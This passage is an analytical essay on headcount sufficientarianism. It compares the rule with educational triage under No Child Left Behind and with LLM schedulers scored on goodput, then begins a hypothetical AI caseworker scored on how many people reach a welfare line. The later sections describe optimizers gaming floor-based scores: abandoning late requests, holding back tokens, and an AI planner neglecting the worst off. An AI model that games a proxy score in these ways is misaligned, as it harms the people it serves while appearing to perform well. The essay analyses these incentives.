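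Knight's excessiveness objection is that this version still demands too much, because any benefit to a person below the line outweighs every benefit above it. With a line of 100, it ranks (100, 100) above (200, 99), so one person loses 100 units so that another can gain one. It also ranks eleven people at 100 above ten at 200 and one at 99. The objection also applies to the headcount rule, because in both examples the preferred outcome has one more person at or above the line.

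In a reply to Knight, Timmer (2022), in *Weighted sufficientarianisms*, points out that the phrase "as close to enough as is possible" covers two aims, getting people to the line and improving the lives of people below it. If the first aim has lexical priority over the second, the view again favours upward transfers. With a line of 10, we would have to prefer (10, 1, 1, 1) to (9, 9, 9, 9). Timmer rejects this and concludes that sufficientarians should weigh the two aims against each other.

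### The headcount as one reason among several

In the 2021 article on thresholds, Timmer argues that critics have misunderstood what defenders of a headcount principle have to claim. Defenders need only claim that an outcome is better in one respect if more people reach the line. This respect outweighs all the others only if we add lexical priority. Timmer also blames the defenders for the confusion, since Frankfurt and Dorsey both stated the principle in its extreme form.

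Take three outcomes for two people, with a line of 10.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| G | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| H | 10 | 1 | 9 |

A sufficientarian could prefer G to F, because a crossing is worth a loss of one unit to person 2, and still prefer F to H, because a crossing is not worth a loss of seven. Timmer doesn't attach numbers to these judgements, but a simple score reproduces them. Let each unit of gap closed count for 1 and each crossing count for an extra *k*. Then G beats F if *k* is more than 0, and F beats H if *k* is less than 6.

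This score would not help the worst off in the six-person case. Any plan that spends 80 units on people below the line reduces the total gap by 80 units, so even a tiny *k* makes the plan with four crossings score highest. To get a different result, we also have to give extra weight to people who are worse off. If, for illustration, a unit counts double while its recipient is below 50, the best plan depends on *k*.

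| Value of a crossing (*k*) | People who cross | Help for the people at 30 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 15 | 95 and 90 | 60 units, which bring both to 50 |
| Between 15 and 40 | 95, 90 and 80 | 45 units |
| More than 40 | 95, 90, 80 and 60 | 5 units |

With the same weights, 98 units for the person at 1 in Shields's example are worth 147, and one unit for the person at 99 is worth 1 + *k*. Helping the person at 99 is therefore better, as the headcount rule implies, only if *k* is more than 146. In Arneson's case, any fixed *k* is too small if enough people are in hell.

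The headcount can also serve as a tie-breaker. Timmer describes a view on which we first apply some principle to people below the line, and then use the count to choose between outcomes that are equally good by that principle. Whether this helps the worst off depends on the principle. If the principle is to minimize the total gap, all plans that use the 80 units below the line are equally good, and we again choose the one in which four people cross. If the principle is to put the worst off first, we raise the people at 10 and 30 to 60 each, and nobody crosses.

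Timmer thinks sufficientarians need some headcount principle, because if having enough is valuable in itself, an outcome in which someone comes to have enough must be better in at least one way. A critic could respond that giving the count less weight only makes the upward transfers smaller. Timmer answers that a principle that is implausible as the whole truth about justice can still be plausible as one consideration.

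That seems right as far as Shields's example goes. The example shows that one crossing is not worth more than 98 units to someone in misery, but it leaves open whether a crossing has any special value. A prioritarian would say that going from 99 to 100 is about as good as going from 98 to 99, and someone who finds this plausible has no reason to include *k* in the score.

Knight notes that a weighted view must specify where the line is, how much priority worse-off people have, and how much reaching the line is worth relative to that priority. Poor choices bring back the earlier problems. If the line is at 100, and a unit below it counts for 101 and a unit above it for 1, then (100, 100) scores 20,200 and (200, 99) scores 20,199. Even without lexical priority, the view favours taking 100 units from one person so that another can gain one.

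Timmer's reply to Knight keeps lexical priority only between people below one line and people above a second, higher one. The lines might mark basic needs and a very good life. Helping people toward the lower line always comes before benefits to people above the upper one, but we weigh it against benefits to people in between. This prevents a large number of luxuries from outweighing help for the poor. Timmer accepts that a minor but real gain for one person below the lower line also outweighs an extra year of life for each of a billion people above the upper one. The priority doesn't apply among people below the lower line, so it doesn't require a worse-off person there to give way to someone nearer to the line.

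### Lowering the line

Timmer remarks that preferring (100, 1) to (99, 99) seems unjust unless the line is very low. A defender of the headcount rule might therefore choose a low line. In the six-person case, a line of 50 would leave only two people below it, with gaps of 20 and 40, and 60 units would bring both up to it. A lower line makes shortages less common and limits how far below it anyone can be.

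In a shortage, the rule can still favour people just below the line over the worst off. With 30 units to distribute and a line of 50, the person at 30 crosses and the person at 10 need not get anything. The objection disappears only if the line is at a point below which partial help is worthless, such as the minimum for survival, which brings us back to Frankfurt's reply.

Setting the line very low also loses much of what made the view attractive. Frankfurt wanted people to have enough to be content, but a rule that counts survivors ranks a world in which everyone barely survives as equal to one in which everyone has a good life. We could add a higher line to fix this, but we would then face the same choice at that line between getting more people across it and helping the worst off.

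### Distrust of numerical examples

Some sufficientarians think examples like Shields's are misleading because their numbers have no real content. We assume the difference between 99 and 100 is trivial. But if 100 is the point at which a person has enough, the difference might be between a life in severe deprivation and a decent one. A critic who calls it "one unit" has then assumed that the line doesn't matter.

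This point has some merit. An example with numbers needs a scale, and without one, readers will supply their own. Shields says what 100 and 1 stand for, but not what it is like to go from 99 to 100.

Knight defends the use of numbers on several grounds. Sufficientarians use them too, as Frankfurt did with his five units. The numbers 99 and 100 are close in the amount of benefit, but the distinctive claim of sufficientarianism is that they may differ greatly in moral importance, and nobody can assess this claim without comparing them. We can also restate the examples without numbers, by describing someone who falls just short of an adequate education or a normal lifespan. Most of the things for which sufficientarians propose a line come in degrees, so some people will only just miss it.

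The philosopher Paula Casal has suggested that sufficiency views get some of their plausibility from being unclear about where the line is. Knight thinks that anyone who refuses to compare people just below the line with people at it invites this criticism. Supporters of the headcount rule cannot refuse the comparison, because applying the rule requires deciding who is on which side of the line.

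Arneson's example contains no units. It describes lives of hellish quality, a moderate quality of life and a person who becomes a tiny bit better off. To reject it, a sufficientarian would have to deny that anyone can be only slightly below the line. That denial may be correct where the line separates life from death, but it is wrong for income or pain.

A related objection is that sufficientarianism gives discontinuous evaluations, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in someone's welfare can make a large difference to the evaluation. Cato and Chung, in *Why Not Prospect Utilitarianism Instead of Sufficientarianism?*, recount that Chung raised this objection in 2017, and also criticized sufficientarianism for choosing the wrong distribution when resources are scarce. The headcount rule is discontinuous at the line, where the smallest possible gain adds one to the count. Defenders can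 say that this reflects a real difference between having enough and not having enough. But they then need to explain why the difference is so great that no benefit to anyone further down can match it, and distrust of numbers doesn't explain this.

### Which versions survive

The objection defeats headcount sufficientarianism as a general view about justice. For welfare, income, schooling and relief from pain, partial help matters to the people who receive it, and a rule that gives it no value will sometimes leave people in misery to give someone else a trivial gain. Zameska's version gives partial help some value, but never enough to outweigh lifting one person over the line, so it fails for nearly the same reason. A determined defender can accept this result in Arneson's case, but Benbaji's example gives them little reason to, because a principle about the size of each person's benefit handles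 both cases better.

The headcount rule is still defensible for a narrow class of problems, in which everyone needs the same indivisible thing and anything less is useless. Even in those cases, such as Frankfurt's survival case, utilitarians can accept the rule as readily as sufficientarians can.

Views that count crossings as one consideration among others also avoid the objection, provided that they give the worse off extra weight and don't place too much value on crossings. So do views that put the worst off first and use the count only to break ties. Neither kind is strict headcount sufficientarianism, because both rank outcomes by more than the number of people who have enough.

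## What schools did when judged by the number of pupils who pass

In the United States, the federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics and to rate schools by the share who reached a set mark, which is close to the headcount rule. Congress replaced the law in 2015. Test scores from the years it was in force let researchers check whether schools favoured pupils near the mark, as one would expect if schools tried to raise their pass rates by helping the pupils who needed the least help to pass.

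### How the law scored schools

Each state chose its own tests and set the line, which was the score that counted as "proficient". The law required each school to make "adequate yearly progress", which the Congressional Research Service's *Adequate Yearly Progress (AYP)* describes as a key concept in the law's requirements. To make that progress, a school needed a large enough share of its pupils to be proficient in each subject. The required share rose over the years and was due to reach 100% in 2014.

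A school failed if it missed the target for its pupils as a whole or for any one subgroup, such as black, Hispanic or poor pupils or those with special needs. *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage* (Lauen and Gaddis, 2012) explains that high-poverty schools that received federal money faced escalating sanctions once they had failed two years running. They had to let pupils transfer elsewhere, then pay for tutoring, and there was a remote possibility that the state would take them over.

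The share of proficient pupils is a floor compliance score, meaning a performance score equal to the number or share of people who meet a set minimum. It did not rise when a pupil improved but stayed below the line, or when an already proficient pupil improved further. Teachers and principals were therefore in the same position as the allocator in the six-person case, with limited teaching time to allocate.

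Unlike the headcount rule, the law also set a target pass rate for each school. Suppose a school has 100 pupils and the target is 60%. If 57 are on course to pass, three more passes would meet the target, while a school with 75 passes would gain nothing from one more. A school that missed the target could still make adequate progress by cutting the share of pupils who were not proficient by a tenth in a year, which also depended on how many pupils crossed the line. The incentive to get more pupils over the line was strongest for schools in danger of failing.

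Teachers also had to guess who would pass. Suppose the same extra tutoring would raise the chance of passing from 40% to 65% for a pupil slightly below the line, from 60% to 78% for a pupil slightly above it, and from 1% to 4% for a pupil far below it. Tutoring these pupils would add 0.25, 0.18 and 0.03 respectively to the expected number of passes. A school that maximizes passes should therefore concentrate on pupils close to the line, on both sides, at the expense of those at the bottom and the top. Education researchers call this educational triage, and the favoured pupils "bubble kids".

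### A school in Texas

In *Below the Bubble* (2005), the sociologist Jennifer Booher-Jennings described an urban elementary school in Texas, a state with its own accountability system. She reported that teachers diverted resources to pupils they thought were on the threshold of passing the state test. They also favoured pupils whose scores affected the school's rating over those whose scores did not.

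In an article the following year, Booher-Jennings quoted a consultant who told teachers to sort their pupils into three colours. Green was for pupils who would definitely pass, yellow for those who could pass with a little extra help, and red for those who had no chance that year or who didn't count. The consultant told the teachers to concentrate on the yellow group, saying, "They'll give you the biggest return on your investment."

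The teachers also made special education referrals for pupils who threatened the school's rating. This could improve the rating without anyone learning more, because it changed which pupils counted towards it. The headcount rule as stated earlier doesn't have this loophole, because it compares outcomes for a fixed group of people.

Case studies can show that triage happens and how teachers come to accept it, but not how common it is. Margaret Heritage, a testing researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in 2007 that focusing on pupils just below the pass mark was an explicit strategy in many districts and schools. Viadero (2007), in *Study Finds No ‘Educational Triage’ Driven by NCLB*, reports her remark but adds that no national study had documented how widespread the practice was. Researchers had to look at test scores to find out whether it affected what pupils learned.

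### Chicago before and after two reforms

The best-known evidence for triage comes from *Left Behind by Design* (2010), in which the economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied two reforms that made more depend on test scores in Chicago. In 1996 the city's school district introduced rules that put schools on probation if too few pupils reached national norms and held back pupils in certain grades who scored below a cutoff. In 2002 No Child Left Behind attached consequences to the Illinois state test.

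They compared pupils who took a test after a reform with pupils who took it before the reform, when less depended on the result. For example, they compared the fifth-graders of 2002 with those of 2001. Both groups had taken the state test in third grade.

1. Use the earlier cohort to work out what fifth-grade score to expect from a pupil with given third-grade scores.
2. Apply this to the later cohort, to estimate how each pupil would have done without the reform.
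3. Group the later cohort by prior achievement, and see which groups did better than expected.

After both reforms, pupils in the middle of the distribution made clear gains in reading and mathematics compared with similar pupils in earlier years, but the lowest achievers did not. Viadero reports that pupils at the top also gained less than those in the middle. The required standards varied between grades and years, and Neal and Schanzenbach found signs that teachers shifted their attention to match.

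Anything else that changed between the two years could affect a comparison of cohorts. For example, a new textbook that suited average pupils but was too hard for the weakest would produce the same pattern. But such a change is a less plausible explanation for the results of two reforms six years apart. The pattern also fits what the headcount rule predicts for additional effort, since the weakest pupils did about as well as similar pupils had before and nearly all of the improvement went to others.

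### A western state without the pattern

Matthew Springer, an education researcher then at Vanderbilt University, reached the opposite conclusion in *Accountability Incentives* (Education Next, 2007). He used mathematics scores from 2002–03 to 2004–05 for about 300,000 pupils in grades 3 to 8 in a western state. The state tested each pupil in the autumn and again in the spring, so Springer could measure what pupils learned within a school year. Within days of the autumn test, teachers also received a projection of each pupil's spring score, which would have shown them which pupils to choose if they had wanted to practise triage.

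Pupils with very low scores tend to score closer to the average next time, whatever their school does. To allow for this, Springer divided the pupils in each grade and year into 20 groups by their autumn scores and compared each pupil's gain with the gains of others in the same group. Under triage, gains should be largest at the line and shrink steadily with distance from it on either side.

The results were very different. In schools that had missed their targets the year before, the lowest performers gained about 0.20 standard deviations more than expected, roughly twice as much as pupils on course to score just below the line. (A gain of 0.20 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.) Pupils who were already proficient did not lose ground in these schools, but they lost a little in schools that had met their targets, where there was less pressure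 to neglect them.

Neal objected that Springer had no scores from before the law and so could not tell what pupils would have achieved without it. This is a real limitation, because comparing pupils only with similar pupils in the same grade and year removes anything that all schools did alike. The method can detect triage only if schools that had failed did more of it than others, though the law did give them more reason to do so.

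The state was also unusual in that about 83% of its pupils were white and its schools were smaller than most and often rural. Adam Gamoran, a sociologist of education, told Viadero, "In smaller schools, it's easier to focus on everyone."

A later study, *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?* (Ballou and Springer, 2017), avoided the problem of the missing baseline. States had some freedom to choose which grades would count toward a school's result as the law came into force, so some grades began to count later than others. The study compared mathematics achievement in a grade before and after it began to count, using data from 2002–03 to 2005–06. It generally found no evidence that pupils near the line gained at the expense of those far below it. It found some signs of a loss for pupils at the top, but these were inconsistent.

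Other studies were also divided. Lauen and Gaddis list two statistical studies that found larger gains for pupils in the middle, the one from Chicago and another from Washington State. They also list five that found no triage of this kind.

### How hard the standard was

Part of the disagreement may come from where states put the line. Lauen and Gaddis imagine one state that sets it at the 5th percentile of achievement and another that sets it at the 65th. In the first state, the pupils near the line are among the weakest, so triage helps low achievers and neglects average and high achievers. In the second, the pupils near the line are above average, and many others are so far below it that a school gains little by helping them. Triage can therefore narrow the gap between strong and weak pupils in the first state and widen it in the second.

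Jennifer Jennings, who had earlier published as Booher-Jennings, and Heeju Sohn tested this idea in *Measure for Measure* (2014), using Houston data from 2001 to 2004, before and after No Child Left Behind took effect. They found that educators under pressure focused on the pupils closest to proficiency, and that the difficulty of the standard determined whether higher or lower achievers gained most. According to The Society Pages' summary, *Testing in the Trenches* (2014), low achievers did worse over time in mathematics, which fewer pupils passed, and better in reading, which more pupils passed. The opposite was true of high achievers.

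The comparison is useful because both patterns occurred in the same district and the same years. A general tendency to neglect weak pupils would not explain why those pupils gained in reading. But the two subjects differ in other ways, so a better test would be to see what happens when a state moves the line within one subject.

North Carolina raised its low proficiency standards in mathematics in 2006 and in reading in 2008. The share of pupils who were proficient fell from 89% to 64% in mathematics and from 88% to 59% in reading. In mathematics, the line in effect moved from about the 11th percentile to about the 36th.

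Lauen and Gaddis used about 1.9 million yearly records from some 500,000 pupils to see how the change affected schools under pressure, defined as those that had missed their targets the year before. Within each school, they compared cohorts taught the year after a missed target with other cohorts. They asked whether the difference grew when the standard rose, and whether it grew more for pupils near the line than for those at least half a standard deviation above or below it. Adding up their estimates for mathematics gives the following effects of pressure, in standard deviations.

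| Pupils' earlier achievement | Before the standard rose | After the standard rose |
|---|---|---|
| Well below the line | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Near the line | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Well above the line | 0.05 | 0.15 |

While the standard was easy, pressure on schools helped pupils well below the line as much as those near it. After the standard rose, pressure helped pupils near the line more than it helped low or high achievers. In reading, the higher standard widened the gap between pupils near the line and high achievers. It also widened the gap between pupils near the line and low achievers, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

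These results fit an earlier study of the same state. In *Status versus Growth*, Ladd and Lauen (2010) found little or no evidence that failing schools in North Carolina ignored pupils far below proficiency. Most of their ten years of data came from before the standards rose, when few pupils were that far below.

The table also shows that the neglect was only partial. The weakest pupils in schools under pressure seem to have gained in mathematics even after the standard rose, though less than pupils near the line. The schools' efforts may not explain all of that gain, because a school that fails after an unusually bad year often does better the next year anyway. The differences between groups are more reliable than the size of any one effect. Even so, the weakest pupils did better than the two people furthest down in the six-person case.

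The difficulty of the standard also helps explain Springer's results. Between 53% and 90% of pupils in the western state were proficient in mathematics, depending on the grade and year, so in many grades few pupils were far below the line. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because these schools did the most for their very weakest pupils, and a school that cared only about passes would have had no reason to do that.

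### Gains on one test but not another

Houston's pupils took a second test of similar reading and mathematics skills, which did not affect their schools' ratings. If teachers had helped pupils near the line to read or calculate better, scores should have improved on both tests. Jennings and Sohn found no effect on inequality in the low-stakes scores. They conclude that teachers emphasized skills specific to the high-stakes test with pupils near proficiency, a practice they call instructional triage.

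How much the neglected pupils lost depends on what the extra attention taught the favoured pupils. If it had taught them more mathematics, the pupils far below the line would have missed something valuable. If it mostly taught them how to answer one test's questions, the weakest pupils missed less, but getting pupils over the line was also worth less than it appeared. Whether this counts as gaming a proxy is a separate question from whether the headcount rule directs help to the right people.

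It may also explain some of the disagreement between studies, because a researcher who looks only at a low-stakes test could miss triage that shows up on the high-stakes test. But it does not explain Springer's results, because the spring test in that study was the one the state used to decide which pupils were proficient.

### Newer evidence on cutoffs

States still use pass marks to judge schools, often alongside other measures. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Texas now grades schools from A to F on both how much pupils know and their progress during the year. An F means at least 65% of a school's pupils tested below grade level.

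Ohio's rules for third-grade reading came especially close to rewarding schools only for moving pupils over the proficiency line. According to Souders and Bifulco (2026), in *The Effect of Retention Threat on Student Learning Gains*, one part of a school's rating gives credit only for pupils who were behind in the autumn and reached proficiency by the spring. The state also paid districts a bonus based on the number and share of proficient pupils. A district with 145 proficient third-graders, or 85% of the total, would have received about $37,100 in 2016–17. One more proficient pupil would have added roughly $500, while a pupil who made great progress but stayed below the line would have added nothing.

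Ohio's third-graders took the reading test in the autumn and again in the spring, and had to reach a set score at least once to be sure of moving up to fourth grade. Pupils who narrowly failed in the autumn still risked having to repeat the year, unlike those who narrowly passed. The two groups were otherwise almost alike, so comparing them shows the effect of that risk. Souders and Bifulco found that pupils just below the cutoff scored 0.077 standard deviations higher in English at the end of the year than those just above it. The effects were largest in schools where many pupils were at risk, which faced the strongest pressure from the state's ratings, and in districts that spent more.

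Unlike the gains in Houston, these appear to reflect real learning. The same pupils gained 0.037 standard deviations in mathematics, which did not affect whether they moved up, and about half of the gain in English remained in seventh grade. Extra help for pupils near a line can therefore improve more than test technique.

The study is strong evidence that a cutoff changes what happens to pupils near it, but it compares pupils on either side of the cutoff, so it doesn't show whether those far below got less help as a result. The threat also applied to the children themselves, who missed fewer days of school, so their teachers may not be responsible for all of the improvement.

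Because of a problem with a new exam, Florida schools did not see pupils' scores for one year, although the scores were valid and researchers could see them later. The economist David Figlio used this to compare pupils with the same scores in years when schools knew the results and in the year when they did not. *Bright Lines, Big Effects*, his summary of this work, reports that the cutoff affected pupils on both sides of it. When educators could see who was proficient, they paid much less attention to other important information about how pupils were doing. A pass mark can therefore change how schools treat pupils even when nobody plans to favour those near it, because people use the label in place of their own judgement.

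### Where triage appeared

The clearest evidence of triage against low achievers comes from places where the standard was hard for the pupils who had to meet it. These include Houston and post-2006 North Carolina, both for mathematics, and Chicago, where many pupils were far below the state's standard.

Pressure on the school also mattered. In North Carolina, schools shifted toward pupils near the line in response to missing the previous year's targets. The final version of the study, Lauen and Gaddis (2016), reported that the harm to low achievers was greatest in the lowest-achieving schools. Jennings and Sohn found suggestive evidence that instructional triage was also most pronounced in such schools. Pupils who are badly behind are therefore most likely to lose out in the schools that have the most of them, which also have the most to fear from another failure.

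Knowing which pupils are near the line does not seem to be enough to make teachers favour them. Teachers in the western state had a projection for every pupil, but the weakest pupils in failing schools still gained the most.

It is less clear how long triage lasts. Sparks (2012), in *Study Finds ‘Bubble Student’ Triage a Gut Reaction to Rising Standards*, reports that in Lauen's preliminary analysis, triage looked like a short-term reaction to the harder tests. Lauen suggested that states that raise their standards suspend the penalties for a while to give teachers time to adjust.

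Schools followed the headcount rule less closely than the allocator in the six-person case, likely for several reasons. One lesson can help a whole class, so time spent on a pupil near the line does not always take time from others. A third-grader who is far behind will be tested again in fourth grade, which gives the school a reason to start helping early. And most teachers want all their pupils to learn, including those who will not pass this year.

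## Computer schedulers scored on requests served in time

Companies that run large language models (LLMs) serve many users from the same processors, so some requests have to wait when traffic is heavy. Software called a scheduler decides which request the model works on next. Engineers often judge a scheduler by how many requests get an answer within a time limit. This is a floor compliance score, like a school's pass rate. A scheduler follows its priority rule every time, unlike a teacher, who may help a weak pupil even if that won't raise the school's rating.

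### Latency targets and goodput

A language model reads the whole prompt, then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Operators set latency targets, also called service level objectives, for how soon the first token should arrive and how long the gaps between tokens may be. *VelServe* (Datta, Khare and colleagues, 2026) requires 99% of the gaps in each answer to last no more than 150 milliseconds.

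Goodput is the rate at which a system completes requests within the target. Atinafu, Lin and Cohen (2026), in *Improving LLM performance through black-box online tuning*, write it as

goodput = (1/*T*) Σᵢ **1**{ℓᵢ ≤ *L*},

where *T* is the length of the measurement period, ℓᵢ is the time that request *i* takes and *L* is the target. The term **1**{ℓᵢ ≤ *L*} equals 1 if the request is on time and 0 if it is late. With a target of 1.2 seconds, an answer after 1.19 seconds counts fully, while an answer after 1.21 seconds counts for nothing, and so does one after an hour. Where there are separate targets for the first token and for the whole answer, a request has to meet both to count, as in *When Does Decomposition Help?* (2026). Over a fixed period, maximizing goodput amounts to following the headcount rule with requests in place of people.

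Some engineers define goodput as the highest request rate at which a set share of requests is on time. Datta and colleagues set that share at 90%. This version resembles the target pass rates of No Child Left Behind. Once 90% of requests are on time, the rest can be a second late or an hour late without changing the result.

### Why goodput rewards abandoning late requests

A request that has missed its target can no longer be counted, and finishing it takes time that could go to a request that can still be on time. In *Revisiting SLO and Goodput Metrics in LLM Serving*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) infer from the formula for goodput that a scheduler built to maximize it will tend to abandon late requests, though their experiments don't test this. They call this behavior unacceptable because a user who dislikes a slow answer will dislike no answer even more.

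Suppose the target is ten seconds, each answer takes two seconds, and the server handles one request at a time. Request A has waited eleven seconds, B eight and C two. A new request arrives every two seconds, starting two seconds from now. A scheduler that always gives priority to requests it can still answer on time proceeds as follows.

| Seconds from now | Request served | Total time from request to answer |
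|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | B | 10 seconds |
| 2 to 4 | C | 6 seconds |
| 4 to 6 | First new arrival | 4 seconds |
| 6 to 8 | Second new arrival | 4 seconds |

Whenever the server finishes a request, another that can still be on time is waiting, so it never gets to A.

Serving A first would make B late as well, because B's answer would then take twelve seconds. But the server could serve A straight after B. C would then get its answer after eight seconds and each new arrival after six, so no other request would be late. Goodput would still be lower, because the server would complete 29 on-time requests in the first minute instead of 30. If we scored the scheduler by the share of requests that are on time, serving A then would not lower its score.

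Serving A may prevent another request from being answered on time, depending on how busy the server is. If a new request arrived every three seconds, the server would run out of other work after eight seconds, and A would get its answer 21 seconds after asking. If one arrived every second, the server could answer only half of them, and each late answer would take the place of one that could have been on time.

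Permanent neglect therefore requires sustained heavy traffic. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) tested several schedulers at about 99% of capacity, with one long request for every nine short ones. None of the schedulers made long requests wait longer and longer as the test went on.

### What later schedulers do with late requests

The scheduler in *Scorpio* (2025) rejects requests before they become late if they cannot meet their targets. *Scorpio* counts each rejection as a miss, so the scheduler can't raise its score by refusing difficult requests, but a rejection still lowers the score no more than a very late answer would. *SLOs-Serve* (2025) describes a gentler policy, in which the scheduler guarantees the targets of the requests it admits and gives the others whatever service it can.

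More often, late requests stay in the system but go to the back of the queue. *Niyama* (Goel, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) moves a request to a separate queue once it has missed its target or is about to, and serves that queue when traffic falls. If it has data on which users pay, it can move non-paying users' requests first.

The test sent the server six requests per second, well above what it could handle. A scheduler that always took the request with the earliest deadline missed every target, because it kept working on requests that were already late while others became late behind them. A version that divided up the work better met 26% of targets, and adding the separate queue raised this to 74%. That is a large benefit to most users, and someone who cared only about total waiting time might well approve of it too.

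Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also give late requests lower priority in *Beyond Greedy Chunking*. They acknowledge that the longest waits sometimes get longer, but call this "a reasonable trade-off" for serving more requests on time.

Datta and colleagues move a request behind the others once even an idle machine could not answer it in time. They compare this to the Moore–Hodgson rule, published in 1968, which minimizes the number of late jobs on a single machine. The rule takes jobs in order of deadline, and whenever one would be late, it moves the longest job accepted so far to the back. That job uses the most machine time but counts as only one job, and the headcount rule passes over the person with the largest gap for the same reason.

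In *Cascade* (2026), by Adnan, Mahapatra and colleagues, the scheduler serves late requests after all the others, "least late first", and never drops them. This guarantee helps little if traffic stays heavy, since A was never dropped either. Serving the least late first also favours requests that have only just missed their deadlines. This preference does not raise goodput, because late requests can no longer count towards it. If newly late requests keep arriving, the ones that have waited longest stay at the back.

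### Long requests

The person at 10 in the six-person case could still reach the line with 90 more units, but no amount of computing can make a late request on time. A closer parallel is a long request that could finish on time but would use much of the server's capacity.

Adnan and colleagues give an example with a target of nine seconds, ten long requests that take six seconds each, and 60 short ones that take a tenth of a second each. If the server takes the short requests first, all 60 finish within six seconds and every long one is late. If it starts with a long request, it has time for only 30 short ones, so 31 requests are on time. Serving the shortest requests first again maximizes the number finished on time.

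They found the same pattern when they simulated a large model on recorded traffic.

| Prompt length | On time, least spare time first | On time, short requests favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| 16,000 to 64,000 tokens | 34.2% | 16.3% |

Because most requests are short, a single figure for the whole system can look good while nearly all the long ones fail. Adnan and colleagues therefore also report Jain's fairness index. If *Aᵢ* is the share of on-time requests in length group *i* and there are *n* groups, the index is

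*J* = (Σ*Aᵢ*)² / (*n* Σ*Aᵢ*²).

It equals 1 if every group does equally well and 1/*n* if one group has all the successes. For the two groups in the table, it is 0.92 under the first policy and 0.69 under the second. It would also be 1 if every group had only 10% of its requests served on time, so it is useful only alongside a measure of overall performance.

### Holding back finished output

Wang and colleagues also found that a server can meet a target for the gaps between tokens without speeding anything up, by holding back tokens that are ready and releasing them at a steady pace.

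Suppose a target allows at most 0.2 seconds between tokens. The model produces ten tokens at intervals of 0.1 seconds, stalls for a second and then continues. If the server sends each token as soon as it is produced, the stall misses the target. But if the server sends the first token at once and then one every 0.2 seconds, it sends the tenth just before the model resumes, and every gap meets the target. The user gets the tenth token 0.9 seconds later than necessary, and no token arrives sooner.

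When Wang and colleagues tried this on a real server, the longest gaps shrank, but users spent just as much time waiting with nothing to read. The trick works because each token's deadline depends on when the previous token arrived, so delivering one token early makes the next one due earlier.

One remedy is to fix the deadlines in advance. *PolyServe* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sets the deadline for token *i* at the target time for the first token plus *i* times the allowed time per token. Sending a token early then no longer makes the next deadline earlier, so there is no advantage in holding it back.

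Datta and colleagues object that fixed deadlines hide pauses, because a server that is ahead of schedule can stop without missing one. In their tests, some pauses lasted up to a second. Which deadline is better depends on how the tokens are used, since a person still reading earlier text may not notice a pause, but a program that turns the text into speech can be held up by every late token.

### Scores that give late answers some value

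Wang and colleagues propose a measure called smooth goodput, which adds up a benefit for each request and divides by time. The benefit is

*n* − α*f*(*l*),

where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, *l* is how long the user has to wait with nothing to read, *f* turns that wait into a penalty and α sets its weight. Their experiments use α = 5.

If *f*(*l*) is the number of seconds, a 100-token answer with five seconds of such waiting scores 75. Under ordinary goodput it would score 0 if those five seconds made it late. Its score falls to zero at 20 seconds, and after that an abandoned request scores better than a completed one unless the measure also penalizes abandonment. The formula therefore removes the incentive to abandon slightly late requests, but not necessarily the incentive to abandon very late ones.

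In *SLO-Aware Scheduling for Large Language Model Inferences*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) cite this criticism of goodput and propose dividing the number of on-time requests by the total time all requests take, including waiting. An unanswered request adds to that total for as long as it waits, so never answering it lowers the scheduler's score.

Their measure can still favour serving a hopeless request last. In one of their examples, three requests arrive together and one can't meet its target. Serving that one early leaves one request on time and a total of 2.7 seconds, for a score of 0.37. Delaying it leaves two on time and a total of 2.9 seconds, for a score of 0.69 (printed as 0.74). The total also doesn't favour whoever has waited longest. If all requests take equally long to process, the total is the same in any order, just as a unit of help reduces the total gap by the same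 amount whichever person below the line receives it.

Atinafu and colleagues subtract a penalty from ordinary goodput: five points for every second by which the 99th percentile of response times exceeds the target. They describe a target for this percentile as a fairness constraint, because it stops a good average from hiding very slow service for a minority. Such a target protects most of that minority, but it doesn't measure how long the slowest 1% wait. They also exclude timed-out and failed requests from the percentile, so a request that never gets an answer may not add to the penalty.

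Engineers can also change the order of service directly. *Fairness-Aware and Latency-Controllable Scheduling for Chunked-Prefill LLM Serving* (2026) describes ageing, in which a request's priority rises as it waits, so that long requests eventually overtake newer short ones. This keeps any request from waiting forever but can reduce the number answered on time. In the queue above, all requests are equally long, so even a slight preference for those that have waited longest would put A first and make B late.

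### How far the comparison goes

A late answer is far less serious than a life below a welfare line. It usually makes someone wait a few extra seconds or minutes, and their next request may well be on time. Such bad luck tends to even out, though less so for people who regularly send long documents.

A late answer to some requests is worthless, such as a suggestion for completing a line of code that the programmer has already typed. Abandoning such a request is as reasonable as giving nothing, in Frankfurt's survival case, to someone who can't get all five units. But a summary of a long report is usually still useful a minute late, even though it then adds nothing to goodput.

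The engineers who design schedulers can also see what their scores reward. Goel and colleagues chose to put late requests in a separate queue, and Adnan and colleagues checked what happened to long requests. Their systems show which behaviour raises the score, but not that software would find that behaviour without a rule. Huang and colleagues' scheduler comes closer to showing this, because it searches possible orders for the one that scores highest. It can put a hopeless request last without being explicitly told to, which makes it more relevant to AI systems that allocate help to people.

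## How an AI system scored on a welfare floor would divide its effort

Suppose an AI system works as a caseworker for the six people below the line. It might fill in a benefit claim for one and look for a cheaper flat for another. It has 80 hours to share out, each hour raises one person by one point, and its operators score it on how many people reach 100. How it divides the hours depends on how its engineers use the score. They could write it into a planning program as the quantity to maximize, train a system on it by trial and error, or just mention it in a language model's instructions.

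### A planner that maximizes the count

A planner has a model of what each hour achieves and compares whole plans before it chooses one. If the effect of every hour is certain, it reproduces the allocation that first helps the people who need the fewest hours to cross the line. Four people cross the line, and the people at 30 and 10 get at most the five hours left over.

Casework is less predictable than that. Suppose a person's final welfare is their starting welfare, plus the hours they get, plus a normally distributed random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Someone with gap *g* who gets *e* hours crosses the line with probability Φ((*e* − *g*)/10), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Extra effort raises this probability at a rate of φ((*e* − *g*)/10)/10 per hour, where φ is the normal density. The figures before anyone has had help are as follows.

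| Level | Gap | Chance of crossing unaided | Increase per extra hour |
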